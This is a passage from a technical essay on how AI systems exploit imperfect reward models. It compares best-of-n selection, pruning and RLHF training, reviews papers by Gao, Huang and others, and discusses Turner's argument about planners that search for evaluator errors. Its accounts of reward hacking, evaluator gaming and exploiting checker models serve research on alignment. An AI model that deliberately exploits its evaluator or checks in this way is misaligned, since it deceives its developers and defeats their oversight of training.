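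In the example above, even heavy-tailed errors only cancel the gains. The true score falls below the base policy's average only if the drafts that the evaluator overrates are also worse than usual, like the polished program with the bug. Unfamiliar drafts are likely candidates because the evaluator scores them least reliably, and a text that the base policy almost never writes often has something wrong with it.

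A small model shows the resulting rise and fall. Let u be an answer's position in the evaluator's ranking, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose true quality equals u for 99 per cent of answers, but the top-scored 1 per cent are worthless. The average quality of a best-of-n answer is then n/(n+1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.49 for one draft, 0.81 for 10, 0.36 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. This evaluator ranks 99 per cent of answers perfectly and works very well with 10 drafts, but with 1,000 it almost always picks a worthless one.

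Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the true score either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. They predict which happens from how true quality changes along the evaluator's ranking. If quality rises with the evaluator's score at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, the true score eventually declines. With the reverse pattern, selection may do harm at first and help later.

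Their statement is too broad because it covers any bounded true score, while the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Suppose quality is 1 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. The average quality of the chosen answer is then 0.51 with one draft, 0.08 with 5, 0.92 with 300 and almost zero with 100,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the best number of drafts, and one who tested up to 300 and saw steady improvement from 5 onwards would have no warning of the later collapse.

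### A rare flaw that outscores every honest answer

A second small model allows a direct comparison of selection and training. Suppose the base policy gives a flawed answer with probability p, and the evaluator scores any flawed answer above every honest one. The flaw might be a phrase that the evaluator overrates. Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever at least one is among the n drafts, which has probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. If the flaw occurs once in 1,000 answers, best-of-16 returns it 1.6 per cent of the time and best-of-1,000 returns it 63 per cent of the time. If it occurs once in a billion answers, best-of-1,000 returns it about once in a million requests.

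For a trained policy, the comparison uses the usual RLHF objective, with β as the weight of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to:

base probability × exp(score/β)

If all honest answers have the same score and a flawed answer scores 25β higher, the exponential factor multiplies the odds of a flawed answer over an honest one by 72 billion. A flaw with a base rate of one in a billion then appears in 98.6 per cent of answers. A selector would need to choose from about 4.3 billion drafts to return it as often.

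| Method | Flaw in 1 of 1,000 answers, gap β | Flaw in 1 of 1,000 answers, gap 25β | Flaw in 1 of a billion answers, gap 25β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | about 1 in 60 million |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 63% | about 1 in a million |
| Trained policy (exact solution) | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

Training does better in the first column. Best-of-n selection ignores the size of the gap, so a flawed answer that scores slightly above the honest ones wins as surely as one that scores far above them. The trained policy hardly reacts to a gap of β, because a larger shift would incur a KL penalty greater than the gain. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, however large the gap. Training can raise an answer's probability by much more, but only when the gap is large. Selection is therefore safer than training when the evaluator greatly overrates rare answers, but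 more dangerous when it slightly overrates fairly common ones.

Real training only approximates the exact solution. A learning algorithm reinforces the answers it samples, and a run that samples a million answers from the base policy has about one chance in a thousand of including a one-in-a-billion flaw. But training can reach such a flaw in stages. Suppose the flaw is an extreme form of overconfident explanation, with two milder forms leading up to it. The mildest occurs once in 1,000 answers, and each further form occurs once in 1,000 cases of the one before. Training samples the mildest form early and makes it common. The next form then occurs about once in 1,000 answers from the new policy, so training makes that one common too, and then reaches the extreme form in the same way. A selector keeps drawing from the base policy, where the extreme form still occurs once in a billion answers.

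A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this kind of damage. With the heavy-tailed errors described above, the base policy produces an answer with an error greater than a million once in a trillion answers. A policy that produced such an answer once in 100,000 times would raise its average score by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.00015 nats. A selector choosing among 1,000 drafts from the base policy would meet such an answer only about once in a billion requests. Kwa et al. prove that under heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high score and an arbitrarily small divergence, but true quality no better than the base policy's. They add that a real training run might not find these policies.

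### Limiting strength with soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks a draft at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always returning the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that as n grows, the distribution of its answers approaches one proportional to base × e^(λ × score), and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This limit is also the exact solution for the trained policy, with λ in place of 1/β. A soft selector with unlimited drafts would therefore have the same weaknesses as an ideally trained policy. When drafts are limited, n restricts how far the selector can move from the base distribution, and λ restricts how strongly it favours high scores.

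Soft best-of-n protects against small overestimates but does little about large ones. In the rare-flaw model with a base rate of one in 1,000, ordinary best-of-1,000 returns a flaw 63 per cent of the time. Soft best-of-1,000 returns one about 0.3 per cent of the time when the gap is 1/λ. When the gap is 25/λ, it returns a flaw almost every time one appears, so the rate goes back to 63 per cent.

Khalaf and colleagues' condition for the best λ is that score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the method returns. A positive correlation means a larger λ would improve quality, and a negative one means a smaller λ would. In their synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the evaluator was wrong about only the top 5 per cent. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning requires a sample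 of answers with known true scores, so the method reduces but does not remove the need for a separate measure of quality.

### A perfect ranking is enough for selection but not for training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an evaluator that ranks every pair of answers correctly always picks the best one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a formal result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and show that there is no comparable guarantee when the evaluator's scores are used for training.

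If three answers have true scores of 1, 2 and 3 and an evaluator scores them 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, the ranking is perfect, so selecting the top-scored answer loses nothing. A training algorithm, however, learns from the differences between scores, and these are so small that training barely favours one answer over another. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the policy currently gives. They prove that the time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases tenfold. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate evaluator can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair.

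The experiments used a large evaluator's scores as the true score. Compressing those scores without changing their ranking produced a second, perfectly accurate evaluator. Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was then trained separately on this evaluator and on five ordinary ones, which ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. The true score rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate evaluator than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary evaluators raised the true score more than training on the true score itself. In longer runs with ordinary evaluators, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

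Slow learning isn't exploitation, because a perfectly accurate evaluator doesn't reward bad answers. The theorem shows that an evaluator can be good in one placement and poor in the other. A developer who tests only an evaluator's ranking accuracy learns a good deal about how it will perform as a selector, but much less about how it will perform as an objective. Even for a selector, the accuracy has to hold among the top-scored drafts, not just in ordinary pairs. The evaluator in the earlier example, which misjudged 1 per cent of answers, would do very well on a test with ordinary pairs.

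### Selecting at every step

A pruner selects many times within a single answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the system drafts 16 continuations and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Each choice can contribute up to 1.84 nats of KL divergence, so the finished answer can be as much as 18.4 nats from the base policy. A selector that reranks finished answers would need about 250 million drafts to move that far, whereas the pruner has written 160 steps, as much text as 16 complete answers. Comparing the two methods by drafts or computing time therefore hides how much more strongly pruning can exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

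The extra selection pressure from pruning at each step lets the search reach answers that reranking would almost never find. Suppose a flawed line of reasoning needs a particular bad choice at each of ten steps, the base policy makes each bad choice one time in ten, and the evaluator always scores it highest. The complete flaw occurs once in 10 billion answers, so reranking 16 finished answers will practically never return it. A pruner that samples 16 continuations at each step finds the bad choice 81 per cent of the time, and makes all ten bad choices in about 13 per cent of its answers. The same arithmetic applies to a good solution that needs ten unlikely insights. Pruning can therefore build good answers that the base policy would almost never write, but it can also build flawed ones if the evaluator is wrong about the steps.

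Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how noise in a process reward model causes such a search to fail. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. They model the reward model's score as the true value plus a limited bias and independent normal noise. The search certainly goes wrong at a step if every viable candidate scores below some cut-off and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it, so the probability of this happening is a minimum failure rate.

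For example, suppose 2 of 16 candidates are viable, and their true value exceeds the others' by twice the standard deviation of the noise. By this bound, a search that keeps one candidate loses both viable ones at least 7 per cent of the time. If that held at each of ten steps, more than half the searches would fail. A search with a beam of four loses both only if at least four non-viable candidates outscore them, which lowers the minimum failure rate per step to just under 0.5 per cent. A wider beam helps a lot here, but Joo and Klabjan stress that it doesn't remove the problem.

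More candidates per step can help or harm. They make it likelier that at least one viable candidate appears, but they also give more non-viable ones a chance of a lucky score. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to locate the turning point. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct, and that its true value is higher than the others' by Δ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n−1)) from it. This bonus exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than:

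1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If the lead equals the noise, the limit is 2 or 3 candidates. The limit rises to 8 when the lead is twice the noise and to 91 when it is three times the noise. Small improvements in the evaluator therefore allow far larger pools.

The formula shows when the best wrong candidate is likely to outscore the correct one. Search isn't necessarily harmful beyond that limit, because the top-scored candidate is still more likely to be correct than one picked at random. Accuracy falls as n grows because the model has only one correct candidate, however large the pool, so every added candidate is wrong. If a fixed share of candidates were correct, accuracy could rise with n despite the same noise, as in the optimiser's curse. The limit is a useful warning for problems where correct steps are very rare, but it doesn't apply to search in general.

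Two proposals make pruning less dependent on the top score. Joo and Klabjan keep candidates that score well but differ from one another, assuming that similar partial solutions have similar errors. If each score could be wrong by up to B, the total error could reach 4B for four near-copies but, under their assumption, only 2B for four unrelated candidates. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) instead accept each proposed step with a probability that depends on its scores, then choose the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, so the evaluator no longer picks it directly. If the evaluator's probabilities are correct and the system can keep drawing proposals until it accepts one, this method samples from the base policy's solutions in proportion to their chance of being correct. With at most five proposals per step, a ten-step solution can move no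 more than 8.1 nats from the base policy.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the evaluator is accurate on average, with mean squared error ε² over answers from the base policy, whereas the models so far assume particular kinds of error. The chosen answer's true score can still fall short of what some better policy would achieve, and the possible shortfall depends on coverage, C. C is small when the base policy has a reasonable probability of writing the better policy's answers and large when it almost never writes them.

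Their bound for best-of-n has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, because a good answer is more likely to be among the drafts when there are more of them. The second, ε√n, limits the evaluator's average error on the selected answers. It follows from a standard inequality and grows with n because selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, and so can concentrate on answers the evaluator misjudges. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 for 4 drafts and 0.4 for 16. At 100 drafts it reaches 1, the full length of the scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

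Such losses can occur. An evaluator that is exactly right about 99 per cent of answers but gives a perfect score to the other 1 per cent, which are worthless, also has ε = 0.1, and best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 63 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and that even the best choice of n leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3). The lowest loss that any method could guarantee with the same base policy and evaluator is of order ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-n achieves the lower loss only under a stricter condition, that no single answer is vastly more likely under the better policy than under the base policy.

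The weakness comes from using one number for two purposes. Raising n finds better answers, but it also increases the pressure on the evaluator. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw a batch of drafts and score them.
2. Use the scores to find a threshold. Answers below it get a weight of zero, and the weight of the others rises in a straight line with their score. A setting β controls how steep the line is.
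3. Draw new drafts one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted draft. If none is accepted, return one more draft from the base policy.

With a gap of 25β, the exponential formula made the rare flaw 72 billion times more likely relative to honest answers, while the straight line makes it only 26 times more likely. A one-in-a-billion flaw stays below one in 30 million, and a one-in-1,000 flaw appears in about 2.6 per cent of answers, however many drafts the system writes. For any fixed β, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as the number of drafts grows, and with the right β the method's loss is of the best possible order. The actual quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

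This caution limits the boost for a rare, outstanding answer as much as for a rare flaw, because the method can't distinguish them. The best β depends on the evaluator's error and on coverage, which developers rarely know, so in practice they must tune it against a measure of true quality.

The straight-line rule exactly maximises the score under a different penalty, the χ² divergence. This divergence averages the squared changes in probability, so it penalises making a rare answer common far more heavily than KL does. Huang and several co-authors had earlier used it in training and proved that it gives the same order of guarantee there. A well-chosen penalty can therefore protect a trained policy as well as a selector, but plain best-of-n with a large n has no such protection.

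## The argument that values should steer planning and not grade plans

The selectors and pruners discussed so far choose among candidates that a base policy generates without using the evaluator, so those candidates exploit the evaluator's errors only by chance. A planner that aims for a high score can analyze the evaluator and tailor plans to exploit those errors. Based on this difference, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of 2022 essays that developers should build agents whose values shape which plans they think of, rather than agents that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest.

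### The two children

Turner's main example is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. Suppose she could choose whether he wants to work hard and behave well, or wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

At first, both motives lead to the same behaviour. The boy who wants high ratings runs each plan through his mental model of his mother and picks the one that scores best. As he gets cleverer, he finds the model's mistakes. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym teacher score a little too high, and his schoolwork suffers. Much later he discovers that the model gives a score of 10 million to a plan to scribble strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle. Good plans normally score 8 or 9, and his motive gives him no reason to reject this one.

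The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to use the blackboard trick, because it isn't work. Turner imagines the boy's first morning at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that he will daydream about it in maths. He sees that the conversation would be the cause, so he decides to get away from it and asks a classmate about a homework problem. His wish to work hard makes him notice a problem and look for a way round it, without comparing every possible way to spend the morning.

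The boy doesn't interfere with his mother's real judgement in either case. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had described a remedy for AI systems that tamper with their source of reward. The agent judges each possible future with its current evaluator, so it sees no gain in altering the evaluator. Turner notes that the boy who wants high ratings already plans this way, and the blackboard trick still gets the highest rating.

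### The argument in steps

Stated as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. When the range of possible plans is very large, any evaluator that people can build gives top scores to some bad plans.
2. An agent that wants the highest-scored plan has a reason to find those plans.
3. The more capable the agent, the better it is at finding them.
4. Such an agent will therefore exploit the evaluator once it is capable enough.
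5. An agent that values the thing itself gains nothing, by its own values, from a plan that merely fools its judgement, and will avoid such plans if it can foresee them.
6. Its judgement therefore doesn't have to withstand a deliberate search for errors, which makes it the better design to aim for.

Turner supports the first premise by pointing to the number of possible plans. An agent with ten options at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Even if the evaluator were a group of people with 5,000 years to study each plan, Turner expects that some plans would confuse or impair those people and lead them to report a huge score. Turner's personal estimate is a chance of about 95 per cent that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 per cent if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

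The optimiser's curse occurs even when the planner has no motive to exploit the evaluator. The second premise adds that motive, which can make even a small search dangerous. In the rare-flaw model, best-of-16 almost never returns a flaw that the base policy produces once in a billion answers, but it returns the flaw 81 per cent of the time if a planner deliberately puts it into one candidate in ten.

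The fifth premise depends on Turner's account of values as many small influences on decisions. A person who likes sweets may have thousands of habits, such as reaching for a sweet on seeing one or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. If one habit were removed, the person would still like sweets. By contrast, when a search over all plans relies on an evaluator, one badly overrated plan can determine the result.

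Turner also expects a reflective agent to judge its own lines of thought. Suppose that working through a plan in detail would persuade the agent to give it the maximum score. An agent that values diamonds can predict that studying such a plan would lead to fewer diamonds, and so decide not to start. But that prediction also comes from a learned model, which may fail on the most unfamiliar plans.

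### How the argument applies to the four placements

Turner criticizes the way an agent makes decisions, not the use of an evaluator in training. If developers reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, the evaluator is an objective, but Turner does not object to that in itself. The rewards change the policy's weights, and the resulting policy may pursue diamonds, high scores or something else. Turner himself proposes training a pretrained model with rewards for collecting diamonds.

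The argument therefore doesn't show that search is safer than training, because it counts equally against a selector that searches an enormous space of plans and a trained policy that plans for a high score. It doesn't count against a selector that compares only a few options. Turner gives the example of thinking of five things to do with a brother and choosing the one that sounds most fun, which Turner doesn't regard as optimising for the rating. Using the evaluator to guide the search and a separate test to judge the results comes closest to the design Turner recommends, because the evaluator influences what the search considers without defining success. But an ordinary guided search has no values of its own, and doesn't reflect on which candidates might mislead it.

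### Comparing a few plans is still selection

Critics replied that useful plans have to be strongly selected, however the agent works internally. Plans drawn at random would be useless, so if an agent considers only two or three plans and they are good, some process must already have selected them, and that process may have its own errors. Plans close to ones people have already tried would be safer, but developers will eventually want new ones.

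Turner's own sketch of a diamond-seeking agent illustrates the problem. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and then repeats a loop:

1. Its world model suggests five changes to the plan.
2. The agent predicts the consequences of the changes.
3. It accepts the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds.
4. When the model can find no further improvement, the agent carries out the plan.

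One critic said this looked like an ordinary planner maximising an evaluator's output. The sketch considers at most five changes at a time, but the selection accumulates, as it does in a pruner. If only one suggestion in ten raises the score, 20 accepted changes can move the plan up to 46 nats from the model's unguided suggestions. A selector would have to choose from more than 10²⁰ finished plans to move that far.

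One of Turner's two answers was that improving a plan locally differs from finding the highest-scored plan anywhere. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, lowers a network's error step by step but doesn't reliably reach the lowest possible error. The critic still thought maximisation was a fair first approximation in both cases. The size of the difference probably depends on the evaluator, because local search may never reach an isolated plan that the evaluator overrates, but it can reach other overrated plans in stages, as training does.

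Turner's other answer was that an agent's training shapes which plans it thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a business owner think of different plans, rather than just rating the same plans differently, because their pasts trained them to notice different things. Similarly, an agent trained to obtain diamonds will mostly suggest ways of obtaining diamonds, while one trained to raise an evaluator's output will also suggest studying how the evaluator works. This answer is more useful because it replaces a claim about motives with one about which plans a planner proposes, which experimenters can observe.

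### A learned value can be wrong too

Training may produce an agent that has its own values, but ones slightly different from those the developer intended. The critics imagined a boy who values challenging work instead of hard work and success, and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. They also imagined an agent whose developers rewarded it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. It made diamonds at first, but later filled the universe with clear quartz. The agent never tried to fool itself, but the outcome is as bad for the developers as if it had exploited an evaluator.

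Turner's reply that values need not be perfect only partly answers this objection. Deleting one of a thousand habits leaves a liking for sweets intact, but the quartz agent has a complete set of habits directed at the wrong thing. One commenter also pointed out that an evaluator made of a billion learned patterns would survive the loss of a few just as well. This tolerance comes partly from having many overlapping parts, which an evaluator can also have.

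Turner accepts that an agent with good values can still make serious mistakes. In one commenter's example, the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, a plan he greatly overestimates. Turner replies that the boy was not looking for a plan that he would overestimate, so such errors should be rarer and less extreme. Turner also accepts that one value can shape a plan so that it misleadingly appeals to another. For example, a person's taste for luxury might lead them to justify buying a golden laptop by focusing on how it helps the economy, which appeals to their generosity.

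### Training has to produce the agent

The critics also argued that developers need a reliable evaluator to instil the right values, even though Turner wants to avoid needing one. Suppose a robot in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they can't tell the picture from real diamonds. They have begun to train a robot that makes pictures. To prevent this, they must correctly judge what the robot did and why, which takes much the same skill as judging its plans.

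Defenders of the argument answer that developers need to judge only the situations that actually occur in training, whereas an evaluator that faces a search over all plans must also be right about every plan the agent could imagine. This advantage is real, and it is largest early on, when the agent is too weak to deceive anyone. But it doesn't guarantee that the values will carry over to situations unlike those in training, and defenders also assume that the agent will eventually become capable enough to protect its own values. Critics doubt that an agent can safely make itself smarter merely because its values were good before. They add that a well-designed evaluator could apply the same caution by examining the planner's reasoning as well as its finished plans, and by rejecting any plan that would make the planner much smarter than the evaluator.

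Another objection is that capable agents may not keep values of this kind. One commenter describes a person who fears spiders but agrees to sleep in a haunted house for a bet, because the person doesn't think of spiders while planning. Someone with the explicit rule "I avoid spiders" would refuse. As agents get better at planning, they may turn more of their habits into explicit goals and then maximise those. The reply was that the explicit rule works only because the old fear still makes thoughts of spiders unpleasant. The disagreement depends on how advanced minds plan, which neither side could establish.

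Turner thinks an agent with a restrained search would beat a rival that searches every plan, because the rival wastes effort defending its evaluator against bad plans that its own search keeps finding. That seems too general given the evidence from ordinary selectors, where a wider search often improves results until errors start to dominate.

### Selection and control

In 2019 Demski distinguished two processes that people call optimisation. In selection, a process scores many candidates and keeps the best, as best-of-n does. In control, a process acts in the world once and adjusts as it goes, as a thermostat does, so it can't try many outcomes and keep the one that scores best.

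A faulty sensor has different effects when it steers a process than when it grades plans. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees low, the room ends up two degrees too warm. A selector choosing among a million heating plans by their predicted thermometer readings might pick one that warms the thermometer with a lamp and leaves the room cold. Even if such plans are rare, the selector can find one, whereas the thermostat only passes on the error its thermometer already has.

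The distinction between selection and control makes Turner's claim that values steer optimisation more concrete. The boy at school mostly uses control, because he notices a problem and corrects his course. But planners often decide how to act by using selection inside a model of the world, and Turner's diamond-seeking agent does this on every pass through its loop. A useful description of a system therefore includes where it compares alternatives, how many it compares and what scores them.

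Using values to steer planning isn't always safer than using them to grade plans. A system that never compares finished plans, but always takes the step that most increases an evaluator's score, can still end up where that score is extremely wrong. The risk depends partly on whether the signal measures the system's distance from a fixed target or is only a score to increase.

### What an experiment could check

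Experimenters could directly test Turner's claim about where plans come from by using two equally able planners, one trained to raise an evaluator's score and the other trained on the true task. The same evaluator would choose among equal numbers of plans from each. If Turner is right, more of the first planner's proposals will be bad plans that the evaluator overrates, even when both planners' proposals have the same average score. If the two sets of proposals have similar errors, the planner's training matters less than Turner argues.

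*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model that assists or checks it when the helper's output is its training signal than when its goal is largely independent of that output. Exploitation should also become more likely as the main system gains computing power. Experimenters can vary the training signal and the computing budget separately to see whether extra computing power does more damage when the helper's score is the goal. The essay adds that a main system which understands its own situation may also have an incentive to exploit the helper, so keeping the score out of training may not be enough to prevent exploitation.

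The range of possible outputs should also affect how easily an agent can exploit its evaluator. Turner expects little trouble from an approval-seeking agent with a small set of actions, but serious trouble if each action can be three paragraphs of English. Another commenter thought a delivery robot would have little ability to game its judge, and a language model much more. An experiment could test this by keeping the evaluator fixed and widening the set of allowed outputs.

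Turner also suggests that the two kinds of agent could be told apart by how they respond to being handed the highest-rated plan in existence. An agent that wants high ratings would gladly carry it out, while an agent guided by its values might study it out of curiosity but wouldn't simply execute it. This would be hard to test on current systems, because a model may have learned to sound cautious without planning cautiously.

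A critic asked Turner to define the agents to avoid in a way that covers systems trained to win human approval, excludes Turner's diamond-seeking agent and explains why only the first kind is likely to fail. Turner offered several definitions but thought none of them sufficient. Without a satisfactory one, a defender of Turner's argument can explain away a failure by saying that the system was optimising for ratings after all.

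The argument also leaves open how much search is too much. Turner accepts a choice among three research projects and rejects a search over every possible plan, but practical systems fall between the two. The limit must depend on how common the evaluator's large errors are, how readily the planner proposes plans that trigger them, and whether the search can reach those plans in small steps. The argument includes no estimates of these factors, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to stop at 16 candidates or 16,000.

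## Language-model experiments with one evaluator used for selection and for training

Experimenters can test whether to stop at 16 candidates or 16,000, at least for one evaluator and one kind of task. The most direct experiments use the same evaluator as a selector and as a training objective. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic one in 2022, and later work still builds on it.

### A large evaluator in place of people

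The gold model that Gao and colleagues used in place of human judges had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. A base policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to instructions, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained evaluators with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices.
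3. Each evaluator served as a selector in best-of-n and, separately, as the objective for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.
4. The gold model scored the results of both.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to best-of-n results with up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the base policy. It predicted the new results well. Both of their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score from the base policy's average:

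Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Training: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β take different values for the two methods. In best-of-n, α is the average gain in gold score per unit of d when d is near zero, before the evaluator's mistakes matter much, and β is the rate at which this average falls as d grows. In training, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and each doubling of d lowers the average gain per unit of d by β log 2. The training formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate for very small changes to the policy.

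Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the base policy's level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance in d and four times the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaked at 19 drafts (2 nats), all the gains would be gone by about 8,100 drafts (8 nats). Under the second formula, the score returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, so it declines more gradually.

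Larger evaluators had smaller values of β under both methods, and in training the researchers could use a single α for evaluators of every size. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked answers little better than chance. A larger base policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the evaluator because it started from a higher gold score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was also almost the same.

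### Why equal KL divergence is not equal optimisation

A graph of gold score against KL divergence is a misleading way to compare how quickly training and best-of-n exploit the evaluator, because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that affect neither the gold score nor the evaluator's score. Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its best gold score and to go past that point, so the graph makes it look much slower to exploit the evaluator.

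Suppose the base policy opens one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and training makes it open every answer that way without changing anything else. The KL divergence rises by 6.9 nats, as much as from choosing the best of about 2,700 drafts, even if neither score changes. Conversely, a small, well-chosen change can alter the scores a lot while adding little KL divergence. The divergence also grows differently under the two methods. In best-of-n, drawing ten times as many drafts adds about 2.3 nats. In training, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps multiply it by about 100.

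Gao and colleagues found that training and best-of-n gave much more similar results when compared at equal evaluator scores. Training had a larger gap between evaluator score and gold score at first, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

Neither selection nor training is clearly the safer use of an evaluator on this evidence. Selection leads to less exploitation per unit of evaluator score when developers stop early. Training produces a better policy if they can find the point where the true score peaks, but most developers have no true score to check. The comparison also comes from one set of tasks and mostly default training settings.

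In this setup, a KL penalty did not reduce exploitation of the evaluator at a given divergence from the initial policy. It limited how far the policy moved, much as ending the run earlier would have. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

### More comparisons allow more search, but slowly

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

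√min(log M, K)

The proof assumes that the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it sets two limits on the gain. A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, under these assumptions, provide no information about any others. If a share p of answers suits a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

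With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Best-of-n has enough KL divergence to reach that limit at about 1,600 drafts, and further search can't raise it. Doubling the comparisons would raise the limit by only 5 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each evaluator they recorded the highest gold score at any number of answers. With the smallest evaluator, √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to √log M to tell which form is right. For the two larger evaluators, √log M fitted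 better. The pattern also held for the two smaller evaluators when noise in the gold model's choices reversed about a third of the labels.

The same law fitted a second method, policy tilting, equally well. This method weights answers according to the exact solution to the usual RLHF problem. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They applied the weights to the 8,192 answers they had already drawn, so their tilting is a form of soft best-of-n and, like any selector, cannot reach a rare flaw in stages. The law therefore fits two kinds of selection, but whether it fits training is still open, and they list it as future work.

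The law also implies that more search eventually stops improving the answers but never makes them worse. This is because the proof assumes that the evaluator gives an average score to any answer it has no data on. A real evaluator can give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, and then more search does harm. Developers can use the law to estimate how much a larger dataset might help, but not to find where their own evaluator starts to fail.

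### A comparison with human judges

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had already compared using an evaluator for selection with using it for training, with people as the final judges. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Its base policy learned by imitating people who used the same text-based browser. The researchers then trained the evaluator on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it both ways.

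People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the base policy 68 per cent of the time. They preferred answers from the policy trained by reinforcement learning 58 per cent of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points. Nakano and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the difference:

- Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at each question, so it spends far more computing on it.
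- Web pages are unpredictable, and a selector can visit many of them before judging which attempt went well.
- Most of the evaluator's training data came from the imitating policy and from best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on a selector's answers than on a trained policy's.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and best-of-n does not.

Only the third concerns exploitation. It also suggests that a selector's apparent safety may come partly from the evaluator's training data, since an evaluator trained on a reinforcement-learning policy's answers might have worked better as a training objective. The result is good evidence that selection worked better in this system, but it compares one selector with one training run. Without a curve for each, we can't tell whether the training run had passed its peak or never reached it.

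Combining reinforcement learning with selection gave little improvement over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods exploit the same evaluator, and that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so there is less to select from.

### Averaging several evaluators

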